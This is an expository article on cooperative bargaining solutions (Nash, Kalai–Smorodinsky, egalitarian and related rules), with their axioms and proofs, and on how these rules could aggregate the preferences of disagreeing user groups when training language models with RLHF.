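# Bargaining solutions and their use for aggregating human preferences in AI training

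## What a bargaining problem is, and how AI training becomes one

A bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more parties can all gain by agreeing, but want different agreements. A party is anyone whose preferences enter the bargain, whether a person, a group, a company, a country or a generation. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for each such problem. The mathematical theory began with *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which treated wage talks between an employer and a union, and trade between two nations, as cases of the same problem. Economists have since proposed several rival rules, and AI researchers have begun to use bargaining solutions to train language models on the preferences of people who disagree.

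A developer usually gives everybody the same model, which is a problem when people want different things. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reproduces this problem on a small scale with 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group wants concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another wants detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third wants technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. No single answer can satisfy all three. If people disagree only about length, the developer can let each user choose a setting, but must still pick a default. Other disagreements, such as which requests a model should refuse, concern how one system behaves towards everyone. In those cases the developer must settle on one policy, meaning the rule that gives the model's probability of choosing each answer to each prompt.

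### Utilities, feasible outcomes and the fallback

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) introduces bargaining theory with a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. The two sides bargain over the tariff that the candidate will charge on European goods during its accession. If they fail to agree, the old tariff stays and the candidate does not join. To turn this into a bargaining problem, an analyst lists the possible agreements, works out what happens if there is no agreement, and replaces each outcome with two numbers, one for how much each side values it.

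That number is a utility. Nash took the method for assigning it from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived utilities from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a Cadillac to a Buick and a Buick to no car. The analyst gives the Cadillac a utility of 1 and no car a utility of 0. If the person finds a Buick exactly as good as a 60% chance of the Cadillac and a 40% chance of no car, the Buick has a utility of 0.6. The analyst could instead use 212 and 32, and the Buick would have a utility of 140. If a function u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. This makes the zero and the unit arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

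So equal gains of 0.3 for two people need not be equal in any real sense. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti holds that comparing gains between people is meaningful in principle, but that an arbitrator can rarely get the information to do it. Much of the dispute over bargaining rules is about whether a rule should rely on such comparisons.

The feasible set contains all combinations of utilities that the parties could reach together, including by lottery. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple choosing between the park and the cinema. If the park is worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and the cinema the reverse, a coin toss is worth 1/2 to each. Such lotteries fill in the straight line between any two feasible points, which makes the set convex. Mariotti points out that convexity can fail when people are unwilling or unable to randomise, or do not value a lottery at its expected utility.

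Some feasible outcomes are wasteful, because another outcome would make one party better off and nobody worse off. The remaining outcomes form the Pareto frontier. In the accession talks, every tariff lies on the frontier, since a lower one helps the Union and hurts the candidate. Ruling out wasteful outcomes therefore doesn't settle which tariff to choose.

The last part is the disagreement point, the utilities that the parties get if they reach no agreement. Negotiators also call it the fallback, the default or the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Kıbrıs notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any party can cause disagreement alone, so no party has a reason to accept less than its fallback. The parties divide their gains, where a party's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. The Nash solution, for instance,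 picks the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains.

Two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point have the same solution, whatever they are about. A party's rights or needs can affect the result only if they are reflected in its utilities or its disagreement payoff. Economists call this feature welfarism, and Kıbrıs reports that critics object to it.

### Training on human comparisons

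Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. The developer starts from a reference policy, a model trained to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model. This gives each answer y a score r(y), and the modelled probability that someone prefers y to y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's answers have moved from those of the reference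 policy. In the ideal case, the trained policy's probability of giving each answer is the reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A small β therefore lets small differences in reward produce large changes in behaviour.

Developers usually pool all annotators' comparisons and fit one reward to them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared truth. If the annotators really disagree, fitting the reward works as a voting rule. Given unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also argues that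 pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference", since the score also depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and on the loss function.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of this loss. Half of a population gives three answers the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Every pair of answers ties in the pooled data because the two halves' preferences cancel out. A single reward fitted to these data cannot identify the middle answer as the compromise, and may by chance favor an extreme answer that gives half the population a reward of 0. A developer who records which half each comparison came from can identify the middle answer.

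### Groups as parties, policies as outcomes

Keeping the labels turns training into a bargaining problem. The parties are groups of users, and the developer fits a separate reward R_m for each group m. The utility of a policy π to group m is its expected reward V_m(π), which averages R_m over prompts and the policy's answers. Each policy yields a list of utilities, one per group, and the lists for all available policies make up the feasible set.

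Lotteries suit this setting because a language model already samples its answers at random. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, a policy that gives each extreme answer half the time has an expected reward of 1/2 for both groups. The middle answer gives the same rewards, so the two policies are the same outcome in utility terms. The middle answer stands out because Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies in this part of their analysis. A developer who allows mixing needs another reason to prefer always giving the middle answer to randomizing between the extremes.

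The fallback has no equally obvious counterpart, and the choice of one greatly affects the result. One candidate is the reference policy, the model everyone would have without preference training. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) makes a similar choice for fair prediction, where the parties are groups of people and the disagreement point is a baseline predictor's accuracy for each group.

Fitted rewards have the same arbitrary zero and unit as utilities. Adding five points to every answer's score changes no predicted comparison, so the data cannot determine the zero. The unit depends on how consistently people choose. Among the simulated raters above, the concise group is 85% consistent and the technical group 80%. If this means that raters pick their group's favoured style that often, the reward gaps are about 1.73 and 1.39. The technical group would appear to care less about style,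 though its raters may only have been less careful.

Measuring utilities also takes more than the usual data. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between two camps with strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough. Some decisions must be made before any data is used, and Zhong and colleagues take as given which parties to include, how much weight each gets and which of their preferences are admissible.

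### An example: dividing a model's effort

Two parties, A and B, divide one unit of a model's effort, such as a training budget split between the tasks each cares about. A gets x and B gets 1 − x. A's utility is x, so every additional bit of effort is worth the same to A. B's utility is √(1−x), so the first bits are worth the most to B, and a quarter of the effort gives B half of its maximum utility. If they don't reach an agreement, neither gets anything, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

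| A's share x | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every division that uses all the effort lies on the Pareto frontier, the curve on which B's utility equals the square root of one minus A's utility. The feasible set is the area under that curve. Lotteries don't extend the frontier here. A coin toss for the whole unit gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, while a fixed division with x = 3/4 also gives B 0.5 but gives A 0.75.

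*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the same pair of utilities for dividing a pie. It interprets the square root as risk aversion, meaning that B would prefer a certain half of the pie to an even chance of getting all of it. One of Kıbrıs's versions of the accession talks also has these utilities, with the Union as A and the candidate as B. A bargaining solution treats the tariff, the pie and the model's effort as the same problem. The example leaves open which point on the curve to choose, and the rules in later sections lead to different points.

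### Nash bargaining and Nash learning from human feedback

Nash's name is also attached to a training method that involves no bargaining. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest rival. This is the π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′), where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′.

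This objective defines a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives the standard definition of a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The Nash bargaining solution is a different concept, though Nash introduced both. The players in the training game are policies, and the people whose preferences are at stake enter only as one pooled probability. The two payoffs always sum to one, so one policy can gain only what the other loses, whereas a bargaining problem requires an outcome that all parties prefer to their fallback. The game also has no disagreement point and no product of gains.

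The confusion is understandable, because the method does respond to disagreement among people. Munos and colleagues construct a population of three types whose majority preferences form a cycle, so that each of three answers loses to one of the others. When one type is slightly rarer than the other two, optimizing a pooled reward puts all the probability on a single answer, while the equilibrium gives each answer close to a third. Without such a cycle, the equilibrium can ignore a large minority. If 51% of people prefer short answers and 49% prefer long ones, the equilibrium is to answer briefly every time, leaving aside any penalty for straying from the reference policy. The Nash bargaining solution would give both groups a positive gain whenever that is possible. Later work such as *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) also seeks an equilibrium between policies.

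### A prediction or a standard of fairness

According to Kıbrıs, a bargaining rule can either describe the agreement that negotiators will reach or prescribe one, as an arbitrator would. Nash's paper is mainly descriptive. He asks how much satisfaction each individual should expect from the situation, assuming both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. But he also calls the results "fair bargains", and later authors have often used the theory as a guide to fair arbitration.

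The economist Ken Binmore, whom Mariotti quotes, considers that a misunderstanding of Nash's motives and thinks other bargaining solutions make better sense as arbitration schemes. Mariotti agrees that Nash's original conditions are poor criteria of fairness, but argues that the solution itself can be defended on other ethical grounds.

AI training needs the prescriptive reading because the groups of users never meet, make no offers and have no veto. A dissatisfied group can stop using the model, but it cannot impose the disagreement point on everyone else. The developer computes an agreement for them, using utilities it has estimated and a disagreement point it has chosen. Evidence that real negotiators tend to end up near the Nash solution would therefore not be enough to justify using it to train a model. Negotiators with poor alternatives often settle for little, and a developer who copies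 that result has to explain why users with poor alternatives should get less from the model.

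## The Nash solution and its axioms

Suppose two parties have utilities u₁ and u₂ under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ without one. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

over the feasible outcomes that leave neither party below its fallback. Without that restriction, an outcome at which both parties lose could win, since two losses also have a positive product.

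For A and B, who divide one unit of a model's effort and get nothing if they disagree, the product of utilities is x√(1−x), where x is A's share. It peaks where 2(1 − x) = x, so A gets 2/3 of the effort and B gets 1/3. Their utilities are then 0.667 and 0.577, and the product is 0.385, compared with 0.354 for an even split and 0.375 for x = 3/4. B gets the smaller share because B's utility rises steeply at first and then flattens. If B's utility were 1 − x, the split would be even. More generally, Kıbrıs reports that a party does better under this rule when its opponent is more averse to risk, at least when the agreements themselves involve no risk.

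Nash illustrates the rule with a barter between two people, Bill and Jack. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. At the solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box, and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because keeping it would change the gains to 14 and 4 and lower their product from 60 to 56. If they could also exchange money, both valued it linearly, and the utilities above were in money, they would make the swap with the highest total gain, 18, and use a payment to leave each with a profit of 9.

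### The four axioms

Nash derived the product from conditions that a solution should satisfy. Later authors usually list four:

- Pareto efficiency: the solution lies on the Pareto frontier. A rule that gave A and B a third of the effort each and left the last third unused would violate this.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility. A rule would violate this if A and B valued effort identically and A got two thirds for having signed up first.
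- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of a party's utility does not change the chosen outcome. A rule would violate this if B's share changed because B's ratings ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the solution, the solution stays the same. A and B would violate this if they settled on x = 2/3, learned that A could never have had more than 0.9, and then moved to another division.

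Only three of these appear as numbered conditions in Nash's paper. Scale invariance is part of his set-up, where he sets the utility of disagreement to zero and treats the remaining choice of unit as arbitrary. His version of efficiency is slightly weaker, since it excludes only outcomes that both parties could improve on. He interprets symmetry as equal bargaining skill. For independence, he argues that two people who would agree on an outcome from a large set should be willing to rule out some of the other outcomes in advance, which leaves them with a smaller set and the same agreement.

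Scale invariance helps developers when some raters are less careful than others. If carelessness shrinks all of a group's reward gaps in the same proportion, the Nash solution does not change. But the axiom also prevents the solution from reflecting real differences in how strongly the groups feel.

The efficiency axiom is almost redundant. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that it can be replaced by a strict form of individual rationality, under which every party must gain something. The strict form is needed because a rule that always chose disagreement would satisfy the other three axioms. To see why the rule must then be efficient, suppose it picks gains of (0.3, 0.3) when (0.6, 0.6) is feasible. If everyone's utilities are halved, scale invariance requires the rule to pick (0.15, 0.15). But if the parties can always throw utility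 away, the halved set lies inside the original one and still contains (0.3, 0.3), so independence requires the rule to pick (0.3, 0.3), which is a contradiction.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to the Nash solution's use of lotteries. If an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, the Nash solution is to toss a coin. But an arbitrator with consistent preferences over lotteries would value the toss at the average of the two possible results, and so could not prefer it to both. Peitler grants that people may like a public coin toss for its own sake, but argues that their utilities should include this preference. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. He instead proposes rescaling each party's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best outcome, and maximising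 the sum.

The objection assumes that a group's choices should follow the same axioms as one person's. It is also weaker for a language model than for a single item awarded by coin toss, where the loser gets nothing. A model that answers the same kind of prompt millions of times and randomises evenly between two styles gives each group its preferred style about half the time.

### Why only the product satisfies them

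The proof shows that any rule that satisfies the four axioms must pick the outcome with the largest product. Nash encloses the feasible set in a square. Kıbrıs uses a triangle, which makes the argument a little easier to follow.

1. Shift the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0). Then divide each party's utility by its gain at the outcome with the largest product, so that this outcome becomes (1, 1). Rescaling multiplies every product by the same constant, so (1, 1) still has the largest one. No other outcome ties with it, because the midpoint between two tied outcomes would be feasible and have a larger product.

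2. No feasible outcome now has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. Suppose that one did, and call it (a, b). Since the feasible set is convex, it contains the whole line from (1, 1) to (a, b). A point a small fraction t of the way along has the product 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1). When t is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product exceeds 1, which contradicts the first step.

3. Draw a symmetric triangle under the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, large enough to contain the feasible set, and treat it as a bargaining problem of its own. Efficiency puts its solution on the line, and symmetry makes the two utilities equal. The solution must be (1, 1).

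4. The real feasible set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is the solution there too. Scale invariance then allows the original units to be restored.

For A and B, the first step divides A's utility by 0.667 and B's by 0.577. An even split then gives (0.75, 1.22), which sums to 1.97, and x = 3/4 gives (1.13, 0.87), which sums to 1.99, while only x = 2/3 gives a sum of 2.

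Most critics of the proof object to the fourth step, which applies the triangle's solution to the real problem even though the triangle contains many outcomes that the parties could never reach. The step uses only the fact that the real feasible set touches the line at (1, 1) and stays below it elsewhere, so the most that each party could have hoped for does not affect the solution.

### Logarithms and implicit weights

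The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the Nash solution also maximises

log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂).

Adding small amounts δ₁ and δ₂ to the two parties' utilities changes this sum by about δ₁/(u₁ − d₁) + δ₂/(u₂ − d₂). Each party's implicit weight is therefore one divided by its gain. At the solution for A and B, the weights are 1.5 and 1.73. A rule that maximised 1.5 times A's utility plus 1.73 times B's would also choose x = 2/3, but nobody could know those weights before finding the solution.

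In effect, the rule compares percentage changes. A 10% increase in one party's gain justifies a 5% cut in the other's, whatever the size of the two gains. If one party gains 0.1 and the other gains 1, an extra unit of utility for the first counts ten times as much as one for the second. Because a gain of zero makes the whole product zero, the rule never leaves a party with no gain when an outcome exists that benefits everyone.

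This protects the badly off only in a narrow sense, since the weight depends on a party's gain and not on its level of utility. A party with a utility of 0.9 and a fallback of 0.85 has gained 0.05, while one with a utility of 0.1 and a fallback of 0 has gained 0.1. The first therefore gets twice the weight, although it may be far better off. The weights also don't measure need, since they depend on the units of utility. If B's utility were measured in units a hundred times smaller, B's gain would be a hundred times larger and its weight a hundred times smaller. The two changes cancel, which is why the rule is scale invariant.

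*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) gives a second derivation of the rule that also uses logarithms, for problems where lotteries may be unavailable. It starts from Arrow's choice axiom, a version of independence for rules that can choose several outcomes at once. Together with efficiency and continuity, this axiom implies that the rule always picks the top outcomes of one fixed ranking. Scale invariance means that multiplying a party's gains by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. Since this multiplication adds a constant to the logarithm of each gain, only differences between logarithms can matter. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti then shows that the ranking must order outcomes by a weighted sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains, and symmetry makes the weights equal.

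### More parties and unequal weights

Nash wrote for two parties, but the argument extends to n parties. The rule maximises the product of all n gains, and the line in the proof becomes the condition that the utilities sum to n. Suppose a third party, C, joins A and B and values effort exactly as A does. The Nash solution then gives A and C each 2/5 of the effort and B 1/5.

If the parties need not count equally, symmetry has to go. Kıbrıs shows that the rules satisfying the other three axioms are the weighted Nash solutions, which maximise

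(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ,

where the exponents are fixed in advance and sum to one. Peitler credits this generalisation to the economist Ehud Kalai, in 1977. Each party's implicit weight becomes its exponent divided by its gain. For A and B, an exponent of p for A leads to x = 2p/(1 + p). Equal exponents give 2/3, as before. If B's exponent is twice A's, they split the effort evenly, and if A's is twice B's, A gets 4/5.

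The axioms do not determine the exponents. Economists usually interpret them as bargaining power, which in Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers comes from patience. A developer could instead set each group's exponent to its share of the users. If everyone in a group has the same preferences and fallback, this gives the same result as treating each user as a separate party, because each group's gain then appears in the product once per member. Giving every group the same exponent would make the result depend on how the developer divides users into groups.

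*The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) uses the Nash product to rank all outcomes by social welfare, whereas a bargaining solution picks only one. It measures each person's utility from an "origin", which is one of the worst states for everyone in the society, and ranks outcomes by the product of the amounts above it. The origin need not be what would happen if people failed to agree, and this can change the result substantially. Suppose A and B divide one unit of effort, and their gains over their fallbacks are x and √(1−x), where x is A's share. Maximising the product of these gains gives A 2/3. If the origin were one unit below A's fallback but equal to B's, the product would be (1 + x)√(1−x), and A's share would fall to 1/3, because A's gain is larger when measured from the lower starting point. A developer who says that a model maximises "Nash welfare" therefore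 also has to specify the origin.

### Replacing or weakening independence

Independence has drawn more criticism than the other axioms. Suppose a technical limit means B can never have more than a third of the effort. The old solution, x = 2/3, is still feasible, so by independence A and B must keep it. But B now gets its maximum, while A gets two thirds of its own. The economist William Thomson, whom Nakada and Nakamura quote, asks why, when a change hurts one party, the compromise should "be prevented from moving against him".

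One answer is that the Nash solution can be derived without the independence axiom. In 1988, Terje Lensberg replaced independence with consistency, which Thomson (2020) describes in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*. Suppose a rule solves a problem for the whole group, and some parties then leave with the utilities it assigned them. The rule is consistent if it gives the remaining parties the same utilities as before when applied to the smaller problem they now face. In the three-party example, if A leaves with 2/5 of the effort, B and C have 3/5 left to divide. The Nash solution gives B one third of that and C two thirds, which is the same 1/5 and 2/5 of the original unit that they had before.

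Only the Nash solution satisfies consistency together with standard axioms, including a continuity condition. The result needs at least three potential parties, since with only two the consistency axiom restricts almost nothing. Thomson shows that a weaker form of continuity is enough. Lensberg's result justifies the Nash solution for many-party problems better than Nash's own argument does, because it does not rely on outcomes that nobody can reach. It does require the same rule to apply to groups of different sizes, which is reasonable to ask of a developer whose user groups come and go.

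Other authors weaken independence and accept a larger family of rules. Nakada and Nakamura object to one part of Arrow's choice axiom. Suppose a society accepts both E, an equal but poor outcome, and U, an unequal outcome with a high total. A third outcome, E′, then becomes available that is better than E for everyone but has a lower total than U. A natural response would be to keep U, add E′ and drop E. Arrow's axiom forbids this because it requires E to remain acceptable if U does.

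Their weaker axioms lead to what they call coarse Nash solutions, which may select several outcomes. One type compares outcomes under several sets of exponents and rejects an outcome only if another is better under all of them. If A's exponent could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, this rule keeps every division from x = 1/2 to x = 4/5. Each coarse solution includes the choices of at least one weighted Nash solution. A developer who cannot justify precise exponents could use such a rule to find a range of defensible policies, but would need some other reason to pick one.

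Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, addresses Thomson's objection more directly. (Kensei Nakamura, a co-author of the coarse Nash paper, is not the Nakamura who wrote with Kaneko in 1979.) His weak independence axiom applies only when all parties have the same maximum utility, both before and after the feasible set shrinks. The limit on B's effort lowers B's maximum from 1 to 0.577 and leaves A's at 1, so the axiom allows the solution to change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, satisfies this axiom but not Nash's. Peitler likewise treats a weak form of independence as a property the two solutions share.

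With the disagreement point at zero, Nakamura divides each party's utility by its maximum. In the simplest version of his family, the rule then takes a set of possible exponents, scores each outcome by its lowest weighted product over that set, and picks the outcome with the highest score. If the set contains only equal exponents, this is the Nash solution. If it contains all possible exponents, the lowest product puts all the weight on the party with the smallest fraction of its maximum, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

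Other sets can give results in between. If A's exponent may lie between 0.48 and 0.52, A's share in the original problem, without the limit on B, is about 0.65, compared with 0.67 under the Nash solution and 0.62 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Widening the range to between 0.44 and 0.56 is enough to reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. The result therefore depends on the range, which weak independence does not determine. Even this simple version needs two further axioms, which Nakamura motivates with a special case about choosing production technologies. Without them the family is much larger, and he considers it too broad.

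Nakamura thinks weak independence is appropriate when an arbitrator wants to reflect the parties' bargaining power. If the aim is instead to maximise a given measure of social welfare, he accepts full independence but questions scale invariance. He therefore also studies rules that keep full independence but weaken scale invariance, requiring the outcome to stay the same only when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same number. These rules include the Nash solution, as well as the egalitarian solution, which makes all gains equal where possible, and the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of gains.

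## The Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and other solutions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced the independence axiom. Their rule, which Howard Raiffa had already proposed in 1953, depends on the best that each party could hope for. A party's ideal is the most it can get at any feasible outcome that leaves nobody below their fallback. The ideal point (a₁, a₂) combines the ideals of both parties, and is usually out of reach. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the frontier outcome at which

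(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂),

so each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. On a graph, it is where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point crosses the frontier.

Suppose two parties have fallbacks of zero and can reach any utilities that add up to at most 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both (1/2, 1/2). Now suppose party 2 can never get more than 1/2. The Nash solution stays at (1/2, 1/2), which is still feasible. But the ideal point moves from (1, 1) to (1, 1/2), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (2/3, 1/3), where each party gets two thirds of its ideal.

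Which answer seems fairer depends on the reason for the cap. If party 2 has modest needs, the Nash solution meets them completely but gives party 1 half of what it could use, so party 1 has some reason to complain. If the cap is a misfortune, such as a language that the model handles badly, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution adds to party 2's disadvantage by giving it less of what remains possible.

### Monotonicity in place of independence

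The replacement axiom is individual monotonicity. If the feasible set grows and the ideals of all the other parties stay the same, the remaining party must not lose. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose two groups of users can each get at most 1, and the best compromise gives both 0.75. The feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), and both solutions pick the compromise. A new training technique then makes (1, 0.7) possible without removing any existing options. The Nash solution moves there because the product rises from 0.5625 to 0.7, so the second group falls from 0.75 to 0.7 even though the technique only added options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.77, 0.77), so both groups gain.

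Kıbrıs gives a short proof that, for two parties, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies the four axioms. When utilities are rescaled so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same utility, k. A smaller problem whose feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so the symmetry and efficiency axioms make (k, k) its solution. The full feasible set contains this smaller set and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity each party must get at least k. Since (k, k) is on the frontier, neither can get more than k unless the other gets less, so both get exactly k. Unlike Nash's proof, this one uses only outcomes that the parties can reach.

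The Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions both give a party less when it is more risk-averse. When A and B divide one unit of a model's effort, each has an ideal utility of 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets their utilities equal, x = √(1−x). A then gets 0.618 of the effort, and both parties get a utility of 0.618. B's risk aversion still leaves B with less than half the effort, but with more than under the Nash solution.

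### Three or more parties

The proof does not extend to more than two parties. Suppose one group of users values only formal answers, another values only casual answers, and a third is equally happy with either. If they disagree, the model refuses to answer, which is worth nothing to anyone. Answering formally half the time and casually the other half gives the groups utilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1. But the third group's utility is always the sum of the other two, so the only policy that gives all three groups the same fraction of their ideal utilities is to refuse every time.

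The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be inefficient when there are more than two parties. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (Roth, 1979) showed that, in this case, no efficient solution has all of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's other characteristic properties.

The usual fix gives up strict equality. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, first maximizes the smallest fraction, then the second smallest, and so on, which gives 1/2, 1/2 and 1 in the example. This rule is efficient, but it satisfies individual monotonicity only for some pairs of problems, and its uniqueness proof uses a version of independence that applies when the ideal point stays the same.

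Treutlein (2023) raises another difficulty in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, where he looks for a compromise that agents with different values could each arrive at without communicating. Suppose two of three players have identical utility functions, and the three must divide a surplus of 1 between those two players' shared goal and the third player's goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, because it maximises g²(1 − g), where g is the shared goal's portion. Treutlein thinks the equal split is wrong because it ignores one of the two players who share a goal.

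Splitting a group of users into two identical groups doesn't change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. This could be an advantage for a developer, because nobody can gain influence by splitting a group this way. It could also be a drawback, because the solution gives a group of a thousand people the same fraction of its ideal as a group of a million.

### The egalitarian solution

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, compares the parties' gains directly. The egalitarian solution is the best feasible outcome at which both gain equally, u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂, and Kalai's wider family of proportional solutions allows other fixed ratios between the gains. The egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity: when the feasible set grows, no party loses, even if the ideals change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates this. In the example with the cap, lifting the cap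 on party 2 only adds options, yet party 1's payoff falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The egalitarian solution is (1/2, 1/2) with or without the cap.

A party that knows it cannot lose from new options has no reason to block them. This guarantee would be useful in AI development, where new techniques keep enlarging the set of possible policies.

The egalitarian solution can be wasteful, however. If party 2 could never get more than 1/4, the rule would pick (1/4, 1/4), although (3/4, 1/4) would help party 1 without hurting party 2. The developer could give party 1 the rest, but this would violate strong monotonicity, because removing the cap would then reduce party 1 from 3/4 to 1/2. Kıbrıs therefore lists only a weak form of efficiency among the egalitarian axioms, which rules out an outcome only if everyone could do better.

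The rule also gives up scale invariance. No rule can satisfy strong monotonicity, scale invariance, symmetry and efficiency together. If one did, it would pick (1/2, 1/2) in the original example. Capping party 2 at 1/2 removes options, so neither party may gain, and efficiency keeps the outcome at (1/2, 1/2). If party 2's utilities are then doubled, scale invariance moves the outcome to (1/2, 1). But the rescaled feasible set contains a smaller symmetric set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1), where symmetry and efficiency require (2/3, 2/3). By strong monotonicity, party 1 should get at least 2/3 in the larger set, but it gets only 1/2.

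Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, found a similar result for games in which subgroups can also make their own agreements. Given some other weak axioms, the only monotonic solutions are egalitarian. These solutions equalise people's utility gains, using utilities that someone has already made comparable between people.

### Why units matter when utilities come from data

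The egalitarian solution is the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution here, x = 0.618, but only because A's and B's ideals are both 1. Suppose an analyst rescales B's utility to 2√(1−x). Every product of gains doubles, so the Nash solution stays at x = 0.667. B's ideal doubles too, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at 0.618. The egalitarian solution now requires x = 2√(1−x), which gives A a share of 0.828. B's share of the effort falls from 0.382 to 0.172, although B's preferences have not changed.

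Larger numbers make B look easy to please, so the rule devotes less effort to B. A fitted reward model can produce the same effect, since more consistent raters appear to have larger reward gaps. Among the simulated raters, the gap was about 1.73 for the concise group and 1.39 for the technical group. If a policy mixes the two styles, and each group likes the fallback no better than the other group's style, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions use each style half the time. The egalitarian solution uses the concise style only about 44% of the time because the concise group rated more consistently.

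A developer could avoid this by putting all groups on a common scale before training, but would need evidence that the scale measures the same thing for everyone, and comparisons between answers do not provide that evidence. *Maximin Relative Improvement* uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution partly because a unit of prediction error may not mean the same for every group.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has its own measurement problem, because it depends on an estimate of each party's ideal. If the developer mistakenly thinks that B's ideal is 2 when it is really 1, A's share falls from 0.618 to 0.39. The Nash solution would not change, because it doesn't use the ideals. Such an error is quite plausible with language models, because the developer has to find a group's ideal by searching for the answers with the highest predicted reward, and these may be unlike any that the group's raters compared.

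### Armstrong's mutual worth solution

Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, proposes a rule that, unlike all those so far, does not ensure that everyone gets at least their fallback. Armstrong imagines a meeting between a galactic republic and a slug that owns at most one leaf. If the two counted equally, a large part of the galaxy's production would go towards satisfying the slug, which the republic would never accept.

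Armstrong's idea is that what each party offers in a trade is influence over its own decisions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Set each party's utility to 0 at the default.
2. Set it to 1 at the outcome the party would choose if it also controlled the other party's decisions.
3. Choose the outcome with the largest sum of these rescaled utilities.

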